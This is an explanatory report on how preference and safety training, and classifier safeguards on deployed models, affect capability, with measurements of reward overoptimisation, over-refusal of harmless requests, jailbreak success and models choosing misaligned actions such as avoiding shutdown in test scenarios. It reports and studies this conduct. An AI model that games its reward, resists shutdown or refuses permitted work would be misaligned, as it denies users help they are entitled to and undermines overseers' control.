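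Instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the starting model, compared with 2.7% for DPO under matched conditions. When DPO followed instruction tuning, it reversed part of the loss. In the Llama models, for example, the drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the PPO model scored well below the demonstrations-only model on reading and translation. The two studies used different algorithms, and InstructGPT started from a model with no earlier instruction training, so they don't show that preference training in general has become harmless.

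Some losses were larger than the 2.7% average. DPO reduced performance in languages other than English by about 9% in some model families, and it made some Llama models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to legal work gained 0.4% on a general knowledge test but lost 16.4% on the multilingual measure. Some of the changes counted as forgetting, such as shorter answers, may be what a particular user wants. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgot, so the pattern Bai and colleagues saw in 2022 does not hold for further training of modern models.

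They also tested a form of weight merging on the instruction-tuned models. Moving the weights back towards the original reduced forgetting but lost a corresponding part of the new legal skill. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' results. They found that averaging weights gave better compromises than other methods, but say it does not eliminate the alignment tax.

### The price of staying close to the reference model

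The KL limit has a cost of its own, measured in reward. Suppose a developer maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, give the standard solution, in which the best policy assigns each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute it into the objective. For any policy at all, the objective then equals β ln Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from π. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is smallest when the policy is π itself.

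The earlier model answered "yes" half the time. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, then with β at 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9 and the odds of "yes" become 9 to 1. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Halving β squares the factor, so the odds become 81 to 1, the average reward 0.99 and the divergence 0.63 nats. The first 0.37 nats added 0.40 to the average reward, and the next 0.26 added only 0.09. In this problem, β is the shadow price of the KL limit.

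A very tight KL limit gives up a lot of reward for a small reduction in divergence. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence for much of training. They explain this with the earlier second-order argument, applied in the opposite direction. Near the reference model, divergence grows with the square of the step, while reward grows in proportion to the step because the reference model had not been optimised for reward. Under a square-root law, cutting the permitted divergence to a quarter still keeps half of the gain, but the reward lost per nat removed grows without bound as the limit approaches zero.

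Developers can also raise the reward without any training by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n. Its divergence from the reference model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.84 nats for n = 16. The formula comes from ranking all the reference model's possible answers from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of n draws lands at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1, and the average logarithm of that density is the value above. It is exact only if no two answers tie. On the yes-or-no question, best-of-16 almost always returns "yes", and its divergence is about 0.69, because most of the sixteen draws are repeats.

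### When more reward makes the answers worse

So far the reward has counted as the true objective, but a reward model only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", measured the difference with a simulation. They let one large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The learned reward kept rising. The true reward, as given by the large model, rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward was close to

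- d(a − bd) for best-of-n
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve gets back to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

Loosening the KL limit can't lower the best achievable true reward, but it can lower the true reward that training reaches, because training picks the model with the highest learned reward. Once the limit is loose enough that the true reward has passed its peak, tightening it raises the true reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no better true reward at a given divergence than training without one, so in their experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

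Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem in real human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a chatbot on one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. This check can miss errors that both reward models share, and crowdworkers' ratings also did not match the reward models' predictions.

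Newer models show a similar reversal. Zhu and colleagues developed a way to adjust the strength of preference training after a model has been trained. A strength of 0 gives the model before DPO, 1 gives the DPO-trained model, and 2 approximates training with half the β. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a reference system's on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

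| Strength | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 20.5% | 9.1% | 25.7% |
| 1.5 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 20.9% | 7.2% | 31.0% |

Three of the four models got worse before the end. In both Llama models, the uncorrected win rate was still rising slowly at that point, which suggests that the extra optimisation made answers longer but not better. The fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, did not show this decline, but on another test, MT-Bench, its score on follow-up questions fell from 7.0 before preference training to 5.6 at a strength of 2, while its score on opening questions rose.

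### Variety and calibration

Accuracy benchmarks usually check one answer per question, so they miss changes in the rest of the distribution. The formula for the best policy shows how large these changes can be. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, so the first is right 70% of the time in such cases. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and β is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the model's confidence rises to 95%. The first answer is still the most likely, so a test that checks only the most likely answer gives the same score as before. But the model is now overconfident, and it gives the second answer only about 5% of the time instead of 30%.

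The GPT-4 Technical Report (OpenAI, 2023) gives an example of lost calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before preference training and other post-training, and matched it much less well afterwards.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison for variety in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They applied PPO, DPO, two relatives of DPO (KTO and ORPO) and best-of-16 to the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model, then measured how much 16 answers to each prompt differed. Every method except ORPO reduced variety as measured by similarity in meaning. But when they averaged this measure with two others, one based on wording and one on whether the answers imply each other, the methods scored about the same as the starting model. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on what counts as a different answer.

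Janiak and colleagues offer indirect evidence on calibration. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not reduce factual accuracy. They suspect overconfidence, since extra randomness has little effect when one answer has nearly all the probability.

A model whose answers vary less doesn't always solve fewer problems. Bai and colleagues gave their largest code models up to 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. A model that repeats itself should do worse on this test, but the preference-trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, once the researchers had tuned the temperature for both.

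The methods also had different side effects. On a set of harmful requests unlike the training data, at the higher temperature, the starting model gave harmful answers to 91%, best-of-16 to 74%, ORPO to 46%, KTO to 34%, and DPO and PPO to about 2% each. The starting model had seen no safety data, so the improvements over it reflect the data as well as the methods. DPO's answers were often longer than the starting model's, while PPO's tended to be more concise. Over-refusal was rare for all of them, partly because the researchers kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 after noticing that false refusals rose steeply beyond that.

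### Can the tax be negative?

Some people conclude from results like Anthropic's that aligning a model can also make it more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-4 is better behaved and far more useful than the base model it was trained from. Leading AI companies all use RLHF, including some that the essay's authors think care little about safety, because a chatbot without it could not compete. The authors hope for more such techniques, which would give even careless developers a reason to build safer systems.

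One commenter replied that the cost still can't be less than zero. The commenter expected a model to improve if developers told their raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. On this view, a helpful and harmless chatbot should be compared with a helpful-only chatbot, not with a base model that barely follows instructions. The authors answered that refusals are a small part of what RLHF changes, and that most of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model comes from other changes.

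That answer is correct about RLHF as a whole, but it supports the commenter's point about what is lost by training for harmlessness. A developer who doesn't care about harm can still use preference training, so the base model is not the best unconstrained model. The large gain over the base model explains why companies adopt RLHF, but it gives them no reason to have raters reward harmlessness unless customers or regulators want it. Another commenter added that alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if safe, very advanced AI remained harder to build than a dangerous version.

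Bai and colleagues also trained helpful-only models, which provide some evidence on the narrower comparison. These models were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, while the models trained on both goals were still very helpful. But the two goals conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse was also true. The conflict was milder in larger models: giving harmlessness ten times the weight in training lowered a reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion.

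Some of the lost helpfulness came from how Anthropic collected the data. Early versions of the chatbot recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good reply to a difficult request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead.

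## How much reasoning ability does safety training take away?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them to do this mainly on mathematics, science and code. This training tends to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so many developers add a stage of safety training afterwards. In published experiments, that stage has lowered average reasoning scores by between 0 and 39 points. Most of this variation comes from differences in training method, not from differences in how safe the models became.

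### The first measurements

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained all of its weights on each of two datasets separately, making five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer responses. In DirectRefusal, every response is the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought for each request.

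The reasoning score below is average accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% |
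| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training on DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by 0.24 points for each point of harmful answers removed. Going from the SafeChain result to the DirectRefusal result lowered it by 0.79 points for each additional point removed. The best achievable tradeoff seems to get steeper as the limit on harmful answers tightens, but two datasets and one training recipe aren't enough to establish the best reasoning score possible at either level of safety.

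Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points on both. SafeChain lowered it by 8 points on one, LIMO-32B, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On the other, a DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1 point, and they guessed that this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain training text.

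### Refusing to do the exam

A model can score badly on a coding test because it has become worse at coding or because it declines to write the code. The safety training dataset DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything fits it perfectly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that models fully retrained on it often refused coding questions. The usual test software had hidden these refusals because it starts each answer with a sentence introducing a Python script, which in effect forces the model to write one. They suspect this is why the SafeChain paper reported high coding scores for a fully retrained model. If a model writes the code once it is given a prewritten opening, the training suppressed its coding ability without destroying it.

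But refusals do not explain the whole loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family, on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. They measured reasoning on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 disciplines), and safety on three sets of harmful requests. They also used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

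| Training data | Reasoning | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

The DirectRefusal and STAR-1 models refused harmless questions equally often, but their reasoning scores differed by 22 points. The R1-ACT model refused far fewer harmless questions, yet its reasoning score still fell by 37 points. R1-ACT trains a model to follow a short, fixed routine of restating the request, judging whether it is harmful and then responding. A plausible explanation for the loss is that the model carried this routine over to mathematics and thought less before answering, even when it did not refuse. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

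### Restricting the change to the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the loss of reasoning ability to how extensively safety training changes the model. When they retrained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal, the change to most layers was spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions. Earlier research suggested that refusal depends on only one or a few directions, so the rest of the change may have disturbed reasoning for no benefit.

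They therefore used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that

new weights = W + (α/r) × BA,

where r is the rank and α a scaling factor. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training then sets 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to its output. An input with no component in that direction passes through as before.

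On three DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, rank-1 training on DirectRefusal gave about the same safety as full retraining and kept reasoning close to its original level. The reasoning tests were AIME, GPQA and two sets of coding problems, and the safety tests were BeaverTails and StrongREJECT, both sets of harmful requests. The 14-billion model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion model a little on AIME, while the 7-billion model improved. Higher ranks did no better, and in the 14-billion model, changing only 16 middle layers out of 48 was nearly enough.

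The paper explains this with a linear model in which safety and reasoning use separate input directions. Training all the weights to convergence on the safety task sets every weight that safety doesn't need to zero, because those weights only pass on noise. This erases reasoning completely. A low-rank update cannot change that much. If safety needs rank k and the developer allows r, the spare rank r − k goes into erasing reasoning, and the share of reasoning lost is at most about

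(r − k)/D,

where D measures how many directions the reasoning ability is spread over. With a spare rank of 2, the bound is 13% when D is 15.5 and under 2% when D is 118.5, two of the values the researchers simulated. Real training stops well short of convergence, so total erasure is an extreme case.

The theory predicts that LoRA will protect a simple ability less well than a complex one. LoRA did give a poor trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability to be preserved was following instructions. But that model also differs from the others in size and training, so this result is only weak evidence for the theory.

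Safety training can preserve reasoning simply because the model learns nothing from it. Xie and colleagues also tried a form of LoRA, with rank 16 and a lower learning rate, on the original DirectRefusal text. The reasoning score stayed at 58.0, but the model's scores on the three main safety tests were the same as before training.

### Text the model might have written itself

Unfamiliar training text is another proposed cause. When a model is trained to imitate text, each token (a word or part of one) changes the weights more if the model gave it a low probability. The upward push on the token's score equals one minus that probability, so it is 0.99 for a token given 1% and 0.10 for a token given 90%. Text from another source contains many low-probability tokens simply because its style and phrasing differ, so training on it also changes the weights in ways that have nothing to do with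 safety.

Xie and colleagues asked the target model to restate each thought and answer in its own words, then trained on the results with the same settings as before. The rewriting raised the reasoning score after DirectRefusal training from 18.5 to 48.7, after R1-ACT from 21.1 to 42.3, and after STAR-1 from 40.7 to 44.1. Average safety remained between 96% and 98%. On the 32-billion-parameter version, training on the original DirectRefusal text lowered the reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0, while training on the rewritten text lowered it to 60.1.

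As they trained the model on more of the original text, up to 600 examples, its answers to mathematics problems looked less like those of the untrained model, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 examples and rewrote a growing share of them, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series apparently include a model trained on 600 unrewritten examples, which scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Two runs with the same training setup may therefore differ by more than ten points, although the overall trends are larger than that.

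Rewriting the training text changes more than how familiar it is to the model. It also replaces one sentence repeated many times with varied ones, and it helped most on the two datasets with the most formulaic thoughts. Rewriting also weakened safety against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, safe answers fell from 98.8% with the original text to 91.2% with the rewritten text, and from 91.6% to 82.0% on the larger model. Some of the recovered reasoning ability may therefore come from less thorough safety training.

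Xue and Mirzasoleiman restricted the weight update without changing the training text, while Xie and colleagues used text more familiar to the model with the same update method. Each change prevented much of the loss in reasoning ability, so unfamiliar text does great damage only when the update is unrestricted. Both changes may work for the same reason, since less surprising text produces smaller updates. Testing this would require training on both kinds of text until the weights had moved equally far, then comparing reasoning ability.

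### Correcting the model's own answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that a model can lose reasoning even when it imitates its own text. Imitation gives equal weight to every token of a fixed answer, but whether the model refuses usually depends on the first few. Their method, OPSA, works as follows:

1. The model answers a request.
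2. A frozen copy of the model sees the same request plus an instruction to refuse if the request is harmful, or to help if it isn't. The copy gives its own probabilities for each token of the answer.
3. Training reduces the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the copy's.

The model differs most from the copy in the first ten tokens, where a harmful answer begins with a word such as "Sure", and much less after about thirty. Later tokens therefore get little correction.

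The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which trains on a fixed set of the model's own safe answers. The researchers drew requests from the same dataset for both methods and retrained all the weights. Each cell gives a safety score followed by average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and code.

| Model | Before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
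| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

The paper's most prominent gains are in the safety score, where OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. That score is 100 minus the average of five percentages, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. In reasoning, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 3.3 and 3.7 points on those two models, but left them 0.3 and 3.7 points below their scores before safety training. Averaged over all five models, ThinkSafe lowered reasoning by 3.5 points and OPSA by 0.4.

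The comparison shows that familiar text alone doesn't remove the loss, because ThinkSafe used familiar text and still had it. It is weaker evidence that correcting fresh answers helps. Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's refusal instruction from 30 candidates based on how often it made harmful answers safe, and there was no such search for ThinkSafe. More than half of the average reasoning advantage also comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA scored ten points higher on HumanEval than the untrained model, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would cause that gain.

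### Removing the conflict from each update

Reinforcement learning offers another way to protect reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on harmful requests and reasoning problems together. GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful request on whether the thoughts assess the request's safety, whether the thoughts and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. For reasoning problems, the grade comes from checks such as running the code or comparing the final number with the correct one.

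At each step, the method calculates one direction of weight change that would improve safety, s, and one that would improve reasoning, r. If they point partly against each other, it removes the conflicting part of s:

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r, whenever s·r is negative.

If r is (1, 0) and s is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected step is (0, 0.8), which still improves safety and, to first order, no longer lowers reasoning. Each step can still lower reasoning by an amount proportional to the square of the step's length, and the paper's theorem bounds the total loss but does not show that it is zero.

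| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

General ability here covers mathematics, coding and MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. The paper lists the 14B model's initial safety score as 65.8, but the model's eight scores average 60.8. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8% and its safe reasoning score rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

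The paper concludes that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the averages support that better than the individual tests do. On the 7B model, the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Removing the gradient correction lowered it only slightly further, to 32.5, and lowered the MATH500 score from 93.1 to 90.6. The baseline may also be too low, since training the original model on SAVeR²'s reasoning problems alone might have improved it. The paper counts any score above the original model's as zero tax, while *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which also adjusts gradients in this way, counts a gain as a negative tax.

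Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, impose a stricter condition. They run ordinary tasks through the model and record the inputs K to each layer. They then allow only changes Δ to a layer's weights W for which ΔK = 0, so (W + Δ)K = WK and the outputs of every layer, including the model's final answer, stay the same on those tasks. In practice, they also allow changes along directions in which the recorded inputs have only small components, and the small effects of these changes can accumulate. The method gives no guarantee for tasks unlike the recorded ones.

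Niu and colleagues report the best safety among the methods they compared and almost no loss on seven general benchmarks, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither is a reasoning model, and the Llama model already refused most harmful requests, giving harmful answers to 1.4% of prompts on one test and 34% on the hardest. A small correction should take away less ability than training s1.1-32B, which answers most harmful requests, to refuse nearly all of them.

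### Starting in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well. They then gave both models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On topics the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had received the same later training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%.

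Average accuracy on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%. That is a loss of 8% of the original score, though Tice and colleagues call it a minimal safety tax, and the drop was uneven. On PIQA, which asks two-option questions about everyday physical situations, accuracy fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing would get 50%. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the average loss to 2 points and kept most of the benefit. Each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so the researchers couldn't train several copies to measure how much scores vary by chance. Two-option questions are also a poor test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these figures are for a different constraint from the others in this section.

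### Refusing harmless requests

Ability tests can miss over-refusal, which Sun and colleagues measured separately on the 7B model with three sets of harmless requests. The original model refused 4.7% of these requests on average. After SAVeR² training, it refused 47.7% when the training data included no harmless examples and 22.3% when it did. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so the 7B model that lost less than a point of general ability seems to be the one that refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

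Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to bring the share of safe answers to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. The ten examples from R1-ACT were all harmful requests, and the model trained on them refused more than half of the harmless questions in XSTest. After training on the full dataset, which also includes harmless requests, the model refused 19%.

Combined scores can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA had a better overall safety score than ThinkSafe, but it refused 21% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 8% for ThinkSafe.

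Among larger models, the refusal rate depends heavily on the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biological research prompts and found overall refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of those and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not simply increase with risk.

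On ordinary traffic, refusals are much rarer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 real chatbot prompts from a collection whose creators had removed toxic ones. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%, and some of those refusals may still have been justified. Beam was less willing to answer harmless requests on subjects close to its safety rules, but this caution did not extend to everyday requests. An average over all users would therefore greatly understate how much help a biologist loses.

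### From small open models to the frontier

Apart from the one 671-billion-parameter run, the retraining experiments used models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Most compare the researchers' own method with other methods at default settings, and many report only one training run. AIME has 30 questions, so each question changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Researchers often don't measure the resulting uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

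Safety scores also depend on the test. The R1-ACT model that gave safe answers to 98.4% of requests on three tests gave harmful answers to 40% of requests on BeaverTails, where a different model judged the answers. Fu and colleagues also attacked their models with a collection of human-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. After OPSA training, Qwen3-8B resisted more than 99% of individual attempts, but at least one jailbreak worked for 62% of the harmful tasks. A method that appears to preserve reasoning at 96% safety may therefore not stop a serious attacker.

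*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and says the methods then available had reduced it but not removed it. Later measurements are close enough to zero that noise could make a small loss indistinguishable from none. The 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues first measured came mostly from a crude training method, since other methods have reached similar safety on related models with much smaller losses.

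Larger models also seem to lose less reasoning ability. With ThinkSafe, the drop shrinks from 7.4 to 3.6 to 0.7 points as the Qwen3 models increase in size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although the larger ones were safer to begin with and needed less correction. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It also found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can weaken safety. Many of the models in the safety-tax experiments were distilled, so they may have needed more correction than a frontier model would.

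Frontier developers can mix safety and reasoning data throughout training and try many recipes, so a loss of tens of points is unlikely, but a loss of a point or two is quite possible. Measuring the loss requires an equally well-trained version of the same model without the safety training, which developers seldom release. Outsiders can study over-refusal more easily by sending harmless requests to the finished product, though their results may reflect external filters as well as the model.

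## What do the safeguards on a deployed model cost its users?

A developer can also put safeguards around a finished model. Unlike refusals learned in training, these can be removed without changing the model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has released each version of its most capable model with safeguards as Claude Fable, for general use, and without them as Claude Mythos, for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The two share the same weights, so any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. The gap was about 5 points on one engineering benchmark and is close to zero on many other tasks, but some biologists can hardly use Fable for their work.

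The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute when it launched Fable 5. Companies that used Fable through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the substitute, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users can therefore get no answer, get a worse one, or lose time when a long task stops partway. The classifiers also use computing power even when they flag nothing.

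### One model in two configurations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 compares the two configurations, Mythos and Fable, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. The tasks include computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. For version 5, Mythos scored 45% and Fable 42%.

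Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.3 to 2.8 points. The 5.1-point gap is therefore about two standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to ten points. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) concludes from the individual standard errors that the gap is real, but the error of a difference is larger than either of them. A better reason to believe in the loss is its known mechanism, which is that a weaker model finished some of Fable's tasks.

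Comparing the two success rates task by task would be more precise, because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, which are the same for both configurations. Anthropic could also use its logs to identify tasks where the safeguards never fire. On those tasks Fable and Mythos are the same model, so any measured gap is due to chance. Suppose the safeguards fired on only 14 of the 66 tasks. Setting the gap on the other 52 to zero would remove their share of the noise, and if all tasks are equally noisy, the standard error would fall from about 2.5 points to about 1.2. An overall loss of 5.1 points would then mean an average loss of 24 points on the 14 tasks.

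The gap may overstate what Fable 5.1's users lose. In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", so the newer ones may interfere less. The system card doesn't list cybersecurity among the benchmark's subjects, as paddo points out, which suggests that the safeguards mostly interrupted harmless work.

The gaps on other tests of version 5 were mostly smaller. In a table by R&D World (2026), Fable trailed Mythos by 0.3 and 0.5 points on two software-repair tests and tied with it on a computer-use test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier edition, Mythos scored 88.0 and Fable 84.3. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the version 5 system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8.

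Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 when it did the whole test, 5.3 points below Mythos. If the interrupted trials had been typical, handing 20.9% of all trials to Opus would have lowered the score by 0.209 × 5.3, or 1.1 points. The measured loss was 3.7 points. Some of the difference may be noise, but the safeguards may also trigger on tasks where Mythos's lead is unusually large, or switching models mid-task may itself lower the score.

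Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again described one model with two levels of safeguards. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses Fable's launch results on coding and Mythos's on cybersecurity and protein design, so it doesn't provide a matched pair of results like the one for version 5.1.

### How to score a blocked task

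Outside testers can't use Mythos as a baseline, so they have to decide what to do with the tasks that Fable's safeguards block. Suppose the safeguards block a share f of all tasks. On those tasks, the stronger model would succeed at a rate m and the substitute succeeds at a rate w. Then

- a user who accepts the substitute loses f(m − w)
- a user who gets no answer loses fm.

Nobody outside the company can observe m, but testers can publish one score that includes the substitute's answers and another that counts blocked tasks as failures. The difference between the two scores is fw, the amount the substitute's answers add. This is neither of the losses above, but if the stronger model would have done at least as well as the substitute on the blocked tasks, a user without a substitute loses at least fw.

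Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in these two ways. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the scores with the substitute, including an overall index of 75.15%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both sets of scores and lists the index as 75.14%. The Fable 5.1 figures come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and test | With the substitute's answers | Blocked tasks as failures | Difference |
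|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |
| Fable 5.1, overall index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

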